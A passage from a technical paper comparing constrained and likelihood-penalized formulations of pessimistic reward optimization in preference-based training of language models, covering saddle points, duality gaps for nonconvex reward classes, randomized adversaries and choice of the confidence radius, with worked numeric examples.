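π\* therefore solves the constrained maximin problem. Since r\* belongs to C(ζ\*), the worst-case value of any other policy π over that set is at most G(π, r\*). This is at most G(π\*, r\*), which is the worst-case value of π\*. The proof assumes only that the saddle point exists and that λ is nonnegative, and it does not use the implied radii of the other policies.

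VPO is a case where the saddle point exists. Let M(r) be the penalized objective when the policy is optimal for the reward r. VPO chooses the reward r\* that minimizes M, then returns the policy π\* that is optimal for r\*, so changing the policy alone cannot improve the objective. It is less obvious that r\* is the adversary's best choice against π\*, because VPO chose r\* while letting the policy adapt to each reward, rather than holding it fixed at π\*.

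Mei and colleagues prove this in three steps:

1. The KL term makes the objective strongly concave in the policy, so each reward function has exactly one best policy. By Danskin's theorem, M then has the same gradient at r\* as the objective with the policy held at π\*.
2. Since r\* minimizes M over a convex class, a small step from r\* toward any other member cannot lower M to first order. Because the gradients agree, it cannot lower the objective with π\* held fixed either.
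3. That objective is convex in r, so if no small step lowers it, no large step does.

The lemma thus relies on a convex reward class, a convex loss and a positive KL weight. Liu and colleagues obtain the corresponding result for RPO by exchanging the maximum and the minimum, which requires a "convex-like" reward class.

Economists have studied the same question in robust control, where a decision maker distrusts a probability model and imagines an opponent who distorts it. The opponent faces either a cap on the relative entropy (a KL divergence) between the distorted and original models, or a penalty proportional to it. In *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004) show that a decision that solves the penalized problem also solves a capped one if the order of maximization and minimization can be exchanged. If the order can't be exchanged, they warn,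 some solutions of the penalized problem may not correspond to any capped problem.

In their setting, the exchange also means that the robust decision is optimal under the worst-case model. VPO depends on the same property, since it fits one pessimistic reward function and then optimizes the policy against it as if it were correct. For a method that trains large networks, this is much simpler than searching for the worst reward again for every candidate policy.

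### From a radius to a coefficient

The other direction starts from a policy π_c that solves the constrained game at radius ζ. Suppose the adversary's problem at π_c has no duality gap, meaning that some multiplier λ\* ≥ 0 satisfies

min over r in R of [G(π_c, r) + λ\*(ΔL(r) − ζ)] = min over r in C(ζ) of G(π_c, r).

As the supporting line of the value curve showed, a convex class and a positive radius are enough for this. For any other policy π, we need only an inequality that always holds:

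min over r in R of [G(π, r) + λ\*(ΔL(r) − ζ)] ≤ min over r in C(ζ) of G(π, r).

The inequality holds because the added term is zero or negative everywhere in C(ζ), and because minimizing over the whole class cannot give a higher value. The right-hand side is the worst case of π at radius ζ, and it cannot exceed the worst case of π_c at that radius. So no policy has a higher penalized score than π_c when the coefficient is λ\*. The term −λ\*ζ is the same for all policies, so it does not affect the comparison.

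If π has the same penalized score as π_c, all the inequalities in the chain become equalities, so π also solves the constrained game. At λ\*, any policy that is optimal under the penalty is therefore also optimal under the hard limit.

This proof assumes nothing about the set of policies, which could contain just two, and it allows a duality gap at every policy except π_c. The corresponding claim by Hansen and colleagues also doesn't require exchanging the maximum and minimum. They note a complication: the best multiplier depends on the decision. Here too, λ\* is the multiplier of the winning policy, which a developer generally doesn't know before solving the constrained game.

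### Linear and quadratic deductions

For linear rewards, the formulas from the fixed-policy case give each policy two possible scores:

- under a hard limit, the estimated value minus s_π√(2ζ/N);
- under a penalty, the estimated value minus s_π²/(2λN).

Doubling the coverage norm doubles the hard limit's deduction and quadruples the penalty's. If we set λ so that a policy with norm s₀ has exactly the radius ζ, the penalty deducts half as much as the hard limit at s₀, the same amount at 2s₀, and more beyond that. The penalty therefore favors well-covered policies over poorly covered ones more strongly than the hard limit does.

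A method called AdvPO uses the linear deduction for language models. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, keep the reward network fixed except for its last layer, which is linear. They let the adversary move the weights of that layer within an ellipsoid of radius b. Their Theorem 4.1 solves the adversary's problem exactly, with the multiplier

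λ\* = √(gᵀM⁻¹g)/b,

where g is the policy's average features minus those of a set of reference responses, and M summarizes the features in the preference data. The total deduction is gᵀM⁻¹g/λ\*, which simplifies to b√(gᵀM⁻¹g). It is linear in the norm only because λ\* grows in proportion to the norm. If one froze λ\*, the deduction would become quadratic.

With M = NH and b = √(2ζ), this multiplier is the s_π/√(2Nζ) derived earlier. But AdvPO's M differs from NH because it adds up the features of both responses in each pair instead of their difference. A comparison between two nearly identical responses therefore adds to M, even though it provides almost no information about the rewards of their shared features.

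AdvPO computes one norm for the whole policy, while several earlier methods penalize each response by its own uncertainty. The average of the norms is never smaller than the norm of the average, so penalizing each response separately is at least as conservative. In comparisons judged by GPT-4 and people, AdvPO beat a version that penalized each response separately using the same uncertainty estimates. It won 36% and lost 24.5% of the comparisons on Anthropic's dialogue data, and won 67% and lost 30% on the TL;DR summarization data. Some of that margin may come from AdvPO's use of reference responses. When Zhang and colleagues removed only those, the full method beat the reduced one by 74% to 17% on TL;DR. The experiments also don't compare the linear deduction with a fixed likelihood coefficient, so they provide little evidence on which works better.

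### A choice between two policies

Suppose there are N = 1,000 comparisons, the radius is ζ = 2 and there is no KL term. Policy A has an estimated relative value of 0.30 and a coverage norm of 1. For policy B, these are 0.60 and 4. If a developer sets the coefficient so that A's implied radius is 2, perhaps because A is close to the model as it was before preference training, then λ = 1/√(2 × 1,000 × 2) ≈ 0.0158.

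| Policy | Estimated value | Coverage norm | Score with ζ = 2 | Score with λ = 0.0158 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 1 | 0.237 | 0.268 |
| B | 0.60 | 4 | 0.347 | 0.094 |

The hard limit leads to choosing policy B, while the penalty leads to choosing policy A. The coefficient that gives A a radius of 2 gives B a radius of 32. At a radius of 32, the adversary may use reward functions under which the data are about 79 trillion times less likely than under the best fit.

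This is consistent with the proof that starts from the radius. The constrained optimum is B, whose own multiplier is 0.0632, four times as large. With that coefficient, the penalized scores are 0.292 for A and 0.474 for B, so B is also the penalized optimum.

Other coefficients give a mixed picture:

| λ | Policy the penalty picks | Its implied radius | Policy a hard limit picks at that radius |
|---|---|---|---|
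| 0.0632 | B | 2.0 | B |
| 0.0300 | B | 8.9 | A |
| 0.0158 | A | 2.0 | B |
| 0.0080 | A | 7.8 | A |

Under the hard limit, B has the higher worst-case value up to a radius of 5, where both policies have a worst-case value of 0.20, and A has the higher one beyond that. If we plot the higher of the two values against the radius, the slope jumps from −0.04 to −0.01 at ζ = 5. For penalty coefficients between the magnitudes of these slopes, 0.01 and 0.04, the policy and reward that the penalty selects do not jointly solve the constrained game at any radius.

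Raising the coefficient never enlarges the implied radius for a fixed policy, but it can when the policy is chosen too. As λ rises past 0.025, the selected policy switches from A to B, and its implied radius jumps from 0.8 to 12.8.

The reward class in this example is convex, so the mismatch comes from the set of policies. If the learner must commit to A or B first, the best penalized score at λ = 0.0158 is 0.268. If the adversary commits first, the learner can respond to the reward, and the value is 0.330. The two values differ, so there is no saddle point.

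### Mixtures of the two policies

A language model already chooses its responses at random, so it can also follow B with probability w and A otherwise. The estimated value of this mixture is 0.30 + 0.30w. Suppose the feature directions of A and B are orthogonal in the sense that u_AᵀH⁻¹u_B = 0. The squared coverage norm is then (1 − w)² + 16w², and the penalized score is

0.30 + 0.30w − [(1 − w)² + 16w²]/(2λN).

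Setting the derivative to zero gives w = (2 + 0.6λN)/34, or 0.34 for λ = 0.0158. The mixture has an estimated value of 0.401, a norm of 1.50 and a penalized score of 0.330. This score equals the value when the adversary commits first, so the saddle point now exists.

The norm is well below 2.01, the weighted average of the norms of A and B, because errors in two unrelated directions partly offset each other. A method that penalizes each response separately does not account for this reduction. In this example, its score would be linear in w, so no mixture could score higher than the better of A and B.

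The implied radius of the mixture is s²/(2λ²N) ≈ 4.5. By the saddle-point proof, a hard limit with this radius must choose the same mixture. We can check this directly. The constrained score is 0.30 + 0.30w − s_w√(2ζ/N), where s_w is the norm of the mixture, and its derivative is

0.30 − √(2ζ/N)·(17w − 1)/s_w.

The derivative is zero at ζ = 4.53 and w = 0.338. Since the score is concave in w, the mixture is the constrained optimum. At the intended radius of 2, however, the derivative is 0.047 at w = 1, so the optimal policy under the hard limit puts all its weight on B. This remains true up to a radius of 2.8.

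| λ | Share on B | Coverage norm | Radius obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0632 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 2.0 |
| 0.0400 | 0.76 | 3.07 | 2.9 |
| 0.0158 | 0.34 | 1.50 | 4.5 |
| 0.0100 | 0.24 | 1.21 | 7.4 |

Each row pairs a coefficient with the radius that matches it exactly. If the policy stayed at B, cutting the coefficient from 0.0632 to 0.0158 would multiply the radius by 16, from 2 to 32. It rises only to 4.5 because the learner moves most of the probability to A, which the data cover better.

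Because the rewritten VPO equation is missing a term, maximizing its score, with the doubled deduction, would put only 0.20 on B in this example instead of 0.34.

The worst-case reward at the saddle point gives A and B the same relative value, 0.258. The adversary has lowered B's advantage until the learner is indifferent between them. We could not recover the 34% share from this reward function alone, because A, B and every mixture of them do equally well under it. This is why Lemma 1 needs a positive KL weight. With the KL term, the worst-case reward has a unique best policy, which VPO can find by ordinary optimization.

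The optimal values of the two games also convert into each other. Let V(ζ) be the value of the constrained game and W(λ) that of the penalized game. When the exchange of maximum and minimum is valid,

W(λ) = min over ζ ≥ 0 of [V(ζ) + λζ], and V(ζ) = max over λ ≥ 0 of [W(λ) − λζ].

Hansen and colleagues derive this pair of formulas for robust control, and *Model Doubt, Risk Aversion, and the Threshold for Trading* (2026) proves a version for an investor who doubts a probability model. In the example, V(4.53) = 0.258 and λζ = 0.072, which add up to W = 0.330. Without mixtures the first formula fails, because the smallest value of V(ζ) + λζ is 0.279 but W is 0.268.

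### Same policy, different ranking

Even when both games yield the same policy, they can rank other policies differently. With ζ = 4.53 and λ = 0.0158, both yield the mixture with 34% on B. But B scores slightly higher than A under the hard limit (0.219 against 0.205) and much lower under the penalty (0.094 against 0.268).

*Robustness and Uncertainty Aversion* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2002) describes the same pattern in robust control, where the two formulations rank plans differently but lead to the same decisions. *Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers* (2018) calls them observationally equivalent because someone who sees only the chosen decisions cannot tell which formulation produced them. The equivalence applies to the optimum over a sufficiently rich set of policies. A developer who uses the penalized score to pick the best of a few finished models cannot rely on this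 equivalence, just as the learner who could choose only A or B could not.

Even when mixtures are available, a developer who wanted a radius of 2 can get a policy suited to a different radius. The coefficient matched to A produces a mixture that is exactly optimal for a radius of 4.5. Under the worst-case reward at that radius, the data are about 93 times less likely than under the best fit, compared with 7.4 times at radius 2. At radius 2, the mixture has a worst-case value of 0.306, which is lower than B's 0.347.

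Hansen and Sargent (2016), in the lecture slides *Constraint and Multiplier Preferences*, argue for treating the radius as the basic parameter. A limit on relative entropy has a statistical meaning, because it relates to how easily data could distinguish two models, and it is natural to hold the limit fixed when comparing plans. A penalty has no such scale, and the same penalty can imply very different entropies in different contexts. They still solve the penalized problem first because it is easier, then find the penalty that gives the intended entropy by the same trial and error that Brooks and Geoffrion describe.

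The same search works for a policy the learner chooses, as long as the game has a saddle point. The selected reward then minimizes M(r), so the proof for a fixed policy still applies, and a larger coefficient never gives a larger radius. Starting from a coefficient of 0.0158 and a radius of 4.5, the developer would raise the coefficient until the radius fell to 2, at 0.0632, and get B. Without mixtures, the search could stop at the first step, because at 0.0158 the penalty gives A, whose implied radius is exactly 2, even though the hard limit with that radius gives B.

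## Duality gaps when the reward class is not convex

If the reward class is convex, every positive radius has a matching coefficient. But most reward models are neural networks, and the functions that a network of fixed size can represent do not form a convex set. For a given policy, each coefficient still matches some radius, because Everett's theorem holds without convexity, but some radii may match no coefficient.

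### A radius without a coefficient

Suppose the class has only three reward functions, like a small ensemble of reward models. For one fixed policy they have these values:

| Reward function | Excess loss | Relative value | Penalized objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| r̂ | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| r₁ | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 + λ |
| r₂ | 2 | 0 | 2λ |

At radius ζ = 1 the confidence set contains r̂ and r₁, so the adversary picks r₁ and the worst-case value is 0.9. No penalty coefficient λ selects r₁, because r̂ has a lower objective when λ > 0.1 and r₂ has a lower objective when λ < 0.9. The penalty selects the best fit, r̂, when λ > 0.5, and it selects r₂, which lies outside the confidence set, when λ < 0.5. At λ = 0.5, r̂ and r₂ tie with an objective of 1.0, while r₁ has 1.4.

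The value curve here is a step function that equals 1.0 for 0 ≤ ζ < 1, 0.9 for 1 ≤ ζ < 2, and 0 for ζ ≥ 2. A line raised from below can touch the curve only where it meets its lower convex hull, which is the highest convex curve that nowhere exceeds it. The hull falls in a straight line from 1.0 at ζ = 0 to 0 at ζ = 2. At ζ = 1 the hull's height is 0.5, and r₁ is 0.4 above it.

This distance is the duality gap. For any λ, subtracting λζ from the minimum of the penalized objective gives a lower bound on the worst-case value at radius ζ. At ζ = 1, the bound is λ for λ ≤ 0.5 and 1 − λ for larger λ, so the best bound is 0.5 and the gap is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The best bound always equals the height of the hull, because the bound for each λ is the height at ζ of a line that lies under the curve.

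A gap can exist even where the two methods select the same reward function. At ζ = 0.5, the confidence set contains only r̂, which every coefficient above 0.5 also selects. But the hull's height at ζ = 0.5 is 0.75, so the gap is 0.25. Complementary slackness fails because r̂ uses none of the radius even though the coefficient is nonzero.

The same thing happens in continuous problems. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) minimizes cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, for x between 0 and π/2. The value curve is √(1 − ε²), a quarter circle that bulges upward. At ε = 0.6 the constrained minimum is 0.8 and the hull is at 0.4. The slope of the curve there is −0.75, so in a convex problem the multiplier would be 0.75. The derivative of cos x + 0.75 sin x is zero at the constrained solution, but the function has its maximum there. The penalized minimum is at π/2 for every coefficient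 below 1 and at 0 for every coefficient above 1.

Ramirez and colleagues point out that a developer cannot easily check for such a bulge in advance. The check requires knowing the curve near the intended limit, which means solving the constrained problem.

### Which way the relaxation errs

A duality gap makes the lower bound more pessimistic, but the bound remains valid. If the true reward lies in C(ζ), the policy's true relative value is at least the minimum of the penalized objective minus λζ, for every λ ≥ 0 and every reward class. In the example, the best coefficient gives a lower bound of 0.5, while the hard limit gives 0.9. A developer who relies on the penalized bound may therefore reject a good policy but will not overstate its worst case.

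The value under the selected reward function is not a safe substitute for this bound, because here a small change in λ takes the method from no pessimism to far too much. At λ = 0.51 the adversary returns r̂, which gives the policy a value of 1.0, above its worst-case value of 0.9. At λ = 0.49 it returns r₂, which gives the policy a value of 0.

A gap can also change which policy wins. The earlier proof that every constrained optimum solves the penalized game for some coefficient required a zero gap at that optimum. Suppose the learner can choose among three policies, with the excess losses of the reward functions as before:

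| Policy | Value under r̂ | Under r₁ | Under r₂ | Worst case at ζ = 1 | Penalized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₁ | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 | lower of 1.0 and 2λ |
| π₂ | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| π₃ | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | lower of 1.2 and 0.6 + λ |

The hard limit selects π₁. The penalty selects π₂ when λ is below 0.25 and π₃ when it is above, so no coefficient selects π₁. Allowing mixtures of the policies does not change this. No mixture does better than π₁ under r₁, so π₁ remains the constrained optimum, and at every λ either π₂ or π₃ still has a higher penalized score than π₁. A developer who ends up with π₃ loses 0.3 of worst-case value at the intended radius.

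### Convexity in functions and in weights

The duality gap depends on the set of reward functions, however the weights encode them. Machine learning researchers often call neural networks nonconvex because the training loss is not a convex function of the weights. This affects whether gradient descent finds the minimum, but it does not by itself create a duality gap. For example, take a single pair of responses and set the reward difference to t = w³, where w is the only weight. The excess loss is not convex in w. But as w runs over all real numbers, so does t, so the class is the same as if t itself were the weight, and there is no gap.

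Linear reward classes are convex whenever their weights range over a convex set, because averaging two linear reward functions averages their weights. One such set is the norm ball of all weight vectors of length at most B. The same holds for norm balls in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, where the reward is linear in possibly infinitely many features. A class that fixes the length at exactly B is not convex, since the average of two different vectors on a sphere lies inside the sphere. AdvPO has no duality gap because its adversary changes only the weights of a linear last layer, within an ellipsoid.

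Averaging the weights of two neural networks with the same architecture gives another network with that architecture, but its output is usually not the average of their outputs. Representing that average can require a network twice as wide. Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2018), in *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks*, proved that the functions of a fixed architecture with at least one hidden layer can form a convex set only if the activation function is a polynomial, which none of the common activation functions is.

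A function is a center of a class if the line segment from it to any other member stays inside the class. In a convex class, every member is a center. Petersen and colleagues show that a network class has at most as many linearly independent centers as the network has weights. With a nonpolynomial activation, however, the class contains infinitely many linearly independent functions, so some of them are not centers and the class is not convex.

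The class is not nearly convex either. For common activations such as ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, an average of members can be arbitrarily far from the class, where distance is the largest difference in output. This is because multiplying a member's last layer by ten gives another member, so doing this to every member in an average makes the average's distance from the class ten times larger. This argument requires unbounded weights. If the rewards are bounded, the largest such distance is finite, but the theorem does not give its size.

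A nonconvex class need not have a gap. The value curve depends on a reward function only through its reward differences on the N compared pairs and the policy's relative value, which are N + 1 numbers in total. If the attainable combinations of these numbers form a convex set, the gap is zero. A network flexible enough to set all of them independently within fixed bounds would meet this condition, but then the comparisons would provide no information about the policy's value, and the worst case would be the lower bound of the class. Useful reward models generalize from the compared pairs to other responses, so their N + 1 numbers are linked, and the theorems of Petersen and colleagues do not give the size of the gap.

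### RPO's convex-like assumption

RPO needs some form of convexity for a different reason, which is to exchange the maximum and the minimum so that the adversary commits to a reward function before the learner responds. Liu and colleagues justify the exchange with their Assumption 5.5. Write Φ(π, r) for the expression inside RPO's maximin problem. The assumption has two parts:

- the reward class R is compact;
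- Φ is "convex-like" on R, which means that for any r and r′ in R and any α between 0 and 1, some r″ in R satisfies Φ(π, r″) ≤ αΦ(π, r) + (1 − α)Φ(π, r′) for every policy π.

A network class is easy to make compact. Petersen and colleagues show that bounding the weights is enough if the activation is continuous and the inputs lie in a compact set. Without a bound on the weights, the class is often not closed, so a sequence of networks may approach a function that no network in the class represents.

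The second part is much harder to satisfy because a single r″ has to work for all policies. The KL terms cancel, which leaves the relative value and the loss. Suppose the difference between r″ and the average αr + (1 − α)r′ varies across responses to some prompt. Then some policy concentrates on the responses where r″ is too high, and its relative value under r″ exceeds the same weighted average of its relative values under r and r′. A lower loss has to offset this excess. The curvature of the logistic loss allows some excess when r and r′ disagree on compared pairs.

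With the reference model as the baseline, as in the assumption's formula, if r and r′ both attain the smallest loss in the class, the class must also contain their exact average, up to a constant for each prompt. Two networks trained from different random starting points may fit the comparisons equally well and still disagree about responses that no annotator saw. In that case the assumption requires a third network of the same size that gives every such response the average of the two rewards.

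Liu and colleagues note that convex classes satisfy the assumption, and give linear and Lipschitz continuous classes as examples. A function is Lipschitz continuous if its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. Many networks have this property, but networks of one size are only a small part of the class of all Lipschitz continuous functions, so the example does not cover them.

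A small example shows how RPO's solution can differ from the maximin solution. Suppose annotators split evenly between a and b, and the class has two reward functions. One assigns 1 to a and 0 to b, and the other does the reverse, so both have the same loss. The reference model, which is also the baseline, outputs a and b equally often. The maximin solution is the reference model itself, with relative value 0 under either reward function. In RPO's order, the adversary must first commit to one of the two, say the one that favors a. With a small KL weight, the learner's best response is to output a almost always. This policy has a relative value near 0.5 under the chosen reward function and near −0.5 under the other, which fits the data equally well. If the class also contained the average of the two, which rates a and b equally, the adversary would choose it and the learner would stay with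 the reference model.

A duality gap can exist even when Assumption 5.5 holds. With only one policy, the assumption holds trivially, since r″ can be whichever of r and r′ has the lower objective. The three-reward class with its single policy therefore satisfies the assumption at every coefficient, but still has a gap of 0.4 at ζ = 1. The assumption allows the exchange of maximum and minimum at a given coefficient, but does not guarantee that the intended radius has a corresponding coefficient.

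### Bounds for nearly convex classes

If a class nearly contains its own averages, the gap should be small. Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, prove a bound of this kind for learning problems with limits on expected losses. To apply it here, take the convex hull of R, which consists of all weighted averages of its members and their limits. Let ν be an error such that every function in the hull has a counterpart in R whose reward differences are within ν on average. This must hold both for the compared pairs and for pairs with one response from the policy and one from the baseline. Then

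duality gap ≤ (1 + Nλ̃)ν,

where λ̃ is the multiplier for the hull at the slightly smaller radius ζ − Nν. The factor N appears because the original bound uses averaged losses.

The argument takes three steps. Let ṽ be the value curve of the policy when the adversary can use the whole hull.

1. The hull is convex, so ṽ has no gap. It also contains R, so any coefficient's lower bound for R is at least its bound for the hull. The best bound for R is therefore at least ṽ(ζ).
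2. Take the worst-case reward in the hull at radius ζ − Nν. The function −log σ changes by no more than its argument does, so the counterpart in R has an excess loss of at most ζ. Its relative value is at most ν higher. Hence v_π(ζ) ≤ ṽ(ζ − Nν) + ν.
3. Since ṽ is convex, it falls by at most λ̃Nν between the radii ζ − Nν and ζ. Combining the three steps gives the bound.

Preference likelihood meets most of the conditions that Chamon and colleagues impose. The relative value is linear in the reward and the Bradley–Terry loss is convex, so the problem falls in the easier of their two cases. The other case allows nonconvex losses but requires data distributions without point masses, which rules out a fixed list of comparisons. The losses are bounded if the rewards are. Their assumption about sampling error is not needed here, because they use it to extend results from a sample to the population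 and the confidence set is defined on the sample.

The difficult condition is strict feasibility, which requires some reward function to satisfy the limit on average loss with a margin of ξ left after subtracting ν. The best fit has zero excess loss and the limit is ζ/N per comparison, so the condition becomes ν + ξ ≤ ζ/N. More data make the condition stricter, because a fixed radius ζ allows less excess loss per comparison. With ζ = 2, ν must be below 0.002 for 1,000 comparisons and below about 0.00003 for the 61,000 pairs of UltraFeedback.

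Chamon and colleagues also bound the multiplier on the averaged loss by B/ξ, where B is the range of the objective. If ν and ξ are equal, the resulting bound on the gap exceeds B, so it is useless. Reducing that bound to about 1% of B with 1,000 comparisons requires ν to be about 0.00002. However, the multiplier may be much smaller than B/ξ. With the coverage norm of 2.18 from the single-pair example and ν = 0.001, the quadratic approximation gives a gap of at most about 0.05.

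Whether real reward networks reach such a ν is unclear. Chamon and colleagues give neural networks as an example of a rich enough class because they can approximate any continuous function. But that approximation result lets the network grow as the required accuracy increases. For a fixed architecture with unbounded weights, scaling the last layer shows that no finite ν exists unless the class can approximate all of its averages arbitrarily well.

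More data do not remove this error either. *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias, 2026) makes this criticism of bounds for a fixed class and proposes kernel norm balls that grow with the sample. The losses in its problems are nonconvex. With the Bradley–Terry loss, which is convex, kernel norm balls have no duality gap even if they do not grow.

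Rahimi and colleagues show that without convexity, the dual problem (the search for the best coefficient) determines only an average of the constraint values of tied solutions, not the constraint value of any single solution. In the three-reward example, the best lower bound at ζ = 1 comes from λ = 0.5, where r̂ and r₂ tie. Their excess losses are 0 and 2, which average 1, so the limit appears to be met exactly even though neither reward function has an excess loss of 1.

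### An adversary that randomizes

The average becomes a valid solution if the adversary may choose a probability distribution q over reward functions. The adversary then minimizes the expected relative value subject to an expected excess loss of at most ζ. Both expectations are linear in q, and any mixture of two distributions is also a distribution, so this problem is convex for every reward class. Its value curve is the lower convex hull of the original problem's value curve.

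At ζ = 1 in the example, the adversary puts half the probability on r̂ and half on r₂, so the expected excess loss is 1 and the expected value is 0.5. This closes the gap by lowering the constrained value from 0.9 to 0.5. The lower bound does not change, because the mean of a linear objective cannot be lower than its smallest value, so the penalized adversary gains nothing by randomizing.

With randomization, the limit set by the radius therefore holds only on average, and the adversary puts half the probability on a reward function outside C(ζ). The statistical guarantee still holds, but is more conservative, because the adversary can still put all the probability on the true reward whenever it lies in C(ζ).

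Letting the adversary randomize over reward functions restores the saddle point in the game with a learner. The penalized objective is concave in the policy and linear in the adversary's distribution q, so the order of the maximum and minimum doesn't matter under mild conditions, such as a compact reward class. When annotators split evenly between a and b, the adversary picks each of the two reward functions with probability one half. The learner then faces their average and has no reason to favor either response.

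In practice, there may be no single pessimistic reward network, so a developer would have to keep several networks and train the policy against a weighted average of their scores. Chamon and colleagues describe an algorithm that produces such a mixture by alternating between solving the penalized problem and adjusting the multiplier. They prove that a solution drawn at random from all rounds nearly satisfies the constraint in expectation. The solutions from individual rounds may jump back and forth, as they would between r̂ and r₂.

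Another approach charges the adversary for concentrating its distribution. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, start from a distribution p that describes beliefs about the reward of a response. The adversary replaces p with a distribution q at a cost proportional to KL(q‖p). Writing λ for the weight on this cost, the solution is

q(r) ∝ p(r)·e^(−r/λ), with an effective reward of −λ log E_p[e^(−r/λ)].

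For an ensemble with equal weights, the effective reward approaches the average score as λ grows and the lowest score as λ goes to zero.

The same formula works for whole reward functions if we replace the reward r in the exponents with the relative value g_π(r). Let p(r) be proportional to e^(−ΔL(r)), the Bayesian posterior when all members of a finite class are equally likely beforehand. The cost λ·KL(q‖p) then equals λ times the expected excess loss, minus λ times the entropy of q, plus a constant. So the KL cost is the familiar likelihood penalty together with a reward for spreading probability over several reward functions. The adversary's choice is

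q(r) ∝ exp(−[g_π(r) + λΔL(r)]/λ).

In the three-reward example this replaces the jump at λ = 0.5 with a gradual shift:

| λ | Likelihood penalty selects | KL cost: weights on r̂, r₁, r₂ | Expected excess loss | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | r₂ | 0.32, 0.15, 0.53 | 1.21 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | r̂ or r₂ | 0.41, 0.18, 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| 0.6 | r̂ | 0.46, 0.20, 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.65 |

A very large λ now returns p instead of r̂. The expected value is then 0.89 rather than 1.0, so some caution remains for every λ.

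If p is Gaussian, the effective value is the mean minus the variance divided by 2λ. For linear rewards with the quadratic approximation, the policy's relative value has variance s_π²/N under p. Its effective value is then g_π(r̂) − s_π²/(2λN), which is also the minimum of the likelihood-penalized objective. The two penalties therefore score policies identically in this case, but they differ when the reward class is not convex.

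Hahami and colleagues let the adversary act separately on each prompt and response. This is simpler to compute, but errors in unrelated directions no longer offset each other when a policy mixes responses.

### A precedent from interactive decision making

Theorists have worked out how much such a relaxation can lose in a related problem, where a learner makes decisions over T rounds in an unknown environment. The decision-estimation coefficient measures how hard the problem is. The learner chooses a distribution over decisions, and an adversary chooses a model of the environment under which those decisions have high regret, meaning they fall far short of the best decision. The model must also be hard to distinguish from a reference model. Foster, Golowich and Han (2023), in *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient*, compare two ways of imposing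 this last requirement. The constrained form limits the expected squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how different two distributions are, to ε². The offset form, which came first, subtracts γ times that distance from the regret.

Here ε² corresponds to ζ, and γ to λ. When the reference model belongs to the class, the constrained coefficient is at most the offset coefficient plus γε², for every γ. As with rewards, the relaxation can overestimate the adversary's strength but never underestimate it.

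The reverse direction is weaker. Foster and colleagues prove that the offset coefficient at γ is at most the constrained coefficient at ε = 1/√γ. For a bandit problem with A actions, the offset coefficient is proportional to A/γ and the constrained coefficient to ε√A, so this inequality bounds the offset coefficient only by a multiple of √(A/γ). The resulting regret bound grows like T^(2/3) instead of √T.

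No better inequality holds in general. For every γ ≥ 1 there is a class whose constrained coefficient is at most of order ε²√γ at every ε between 0 and 1, while its offset coefficient at γ is at least of order 1/√γ. The class depends on γ, so this does not show that a single class has such a gap at every γ.

A further example allows γ to vary. For a class that depends on T, an algorithm based on the constrained form is guaranteed regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound based on the offset form is at least of order T^(5/8), even after minimizing over γ. For a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the two bounds are about 1,000 and 5,600. This compares guarantees and does not prove that an offset algorithm would have the larger regret.

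The loss is much smaller when only the final decision counts and the learner may explore with a separate distribution. The two forms then agree up to logarithmic factors in most cases, although the conversion can fail to preserve rates faster than 1/√T. Learning from a fixed set of preferences is also evaluated only on the final policy, but it involves no exploration and uses a different measure of fit, so neither result applies directly.

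Foster and colleagues also find a fix for the regret setting. If they remove models whose best achievable reward exceeds the reference model's by more than a certain amount, the constrained and offset forms become nearly equivalent, under a condition on how fast the constrained coefficient grows. This restriction on the models has to be added only to the offset form, because the constrained form already includes it.

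A similar cap works in the three-reward example. If we exclude reward functions that lower the policy's value by more than 0.5, r₂ is removed. Any coefficient below 0.1 then selects r₁, and the gap at ζ = 1 disappears. The hard limit already excluded r₂ because of its poor fit, but with a penalty the developer has to set a second limit, and in a large class may not know what value to choose.

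## Computing the multiplier from the data

A developer has to choose the hard limit, ζ, before setting a penalty to reproduce it. FREEHAND's guarantee requires the confidence set to contain the true reward function, so ζ cannot be too small. But an unnecessarily large ζ lowers the worst-case value of every policy except the baseline, and can lead the learner to reject good policies.

### Choosing the radius

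Zhan and colleagues set the radius to

ζ = c·log(𝒩(1/N)/δ),

where δ is the acceptable probability of failure and 𝒩 is a bracketing number, which measures the size of the reward class. A bracket consists of a lower and an upper function, each of which gives a number for both outcomes of every possible comparison. It contains a reward function if the predicted preference probabilities always lie between the two. The width of a bracket is the difference between its functions, added over the two outcomes, for the comparison where this sum is largest. 𝒩(ε) is the smallest number of brackets of width at most ε that together contain the whole class. For linear rewards with d features, log 𝒩(1/N) grows at most like d log N.

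The theorem describes c as a universal constant but gives no value for it, so nobody can program the formula as it stands. However, the proof implies a usable value:

1. Take the upper function of one bracket and divide its probability for each observed choice by the true probability. The product of these ratios over all N comparisons has an expected value of at most (1 + 1/N)^N, which is less than e.
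2. By Markov's inequality, the product exceeds e𝒩/δ with probability at most δ/𝒩. With probability at least 1 − δ, this happens for none of the 𝒩 brackets.
3. The best fit r̂ lies in some bracket, so its likelihood is no higher than that of the bracket's upper function. The excess loss of the true reward is therefore at most log(𝒩/δ) + 1.

So ζ = log(𝒩/δ) + 1 is enough for the set to contain the true reward.

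Averaging over the class instead of counting brackets often gives a smaller radius. Before seeing the data, choose any probability distribution q over reward functions. For each reward function, the likelihood of the data divided by their likelihood under the true reward has an expected value of 1, so the average of this ratio under q does too. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ,

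ΔL(true reward) ≤ log(1/δ) − log E_q[e^(−ΔL(r))].

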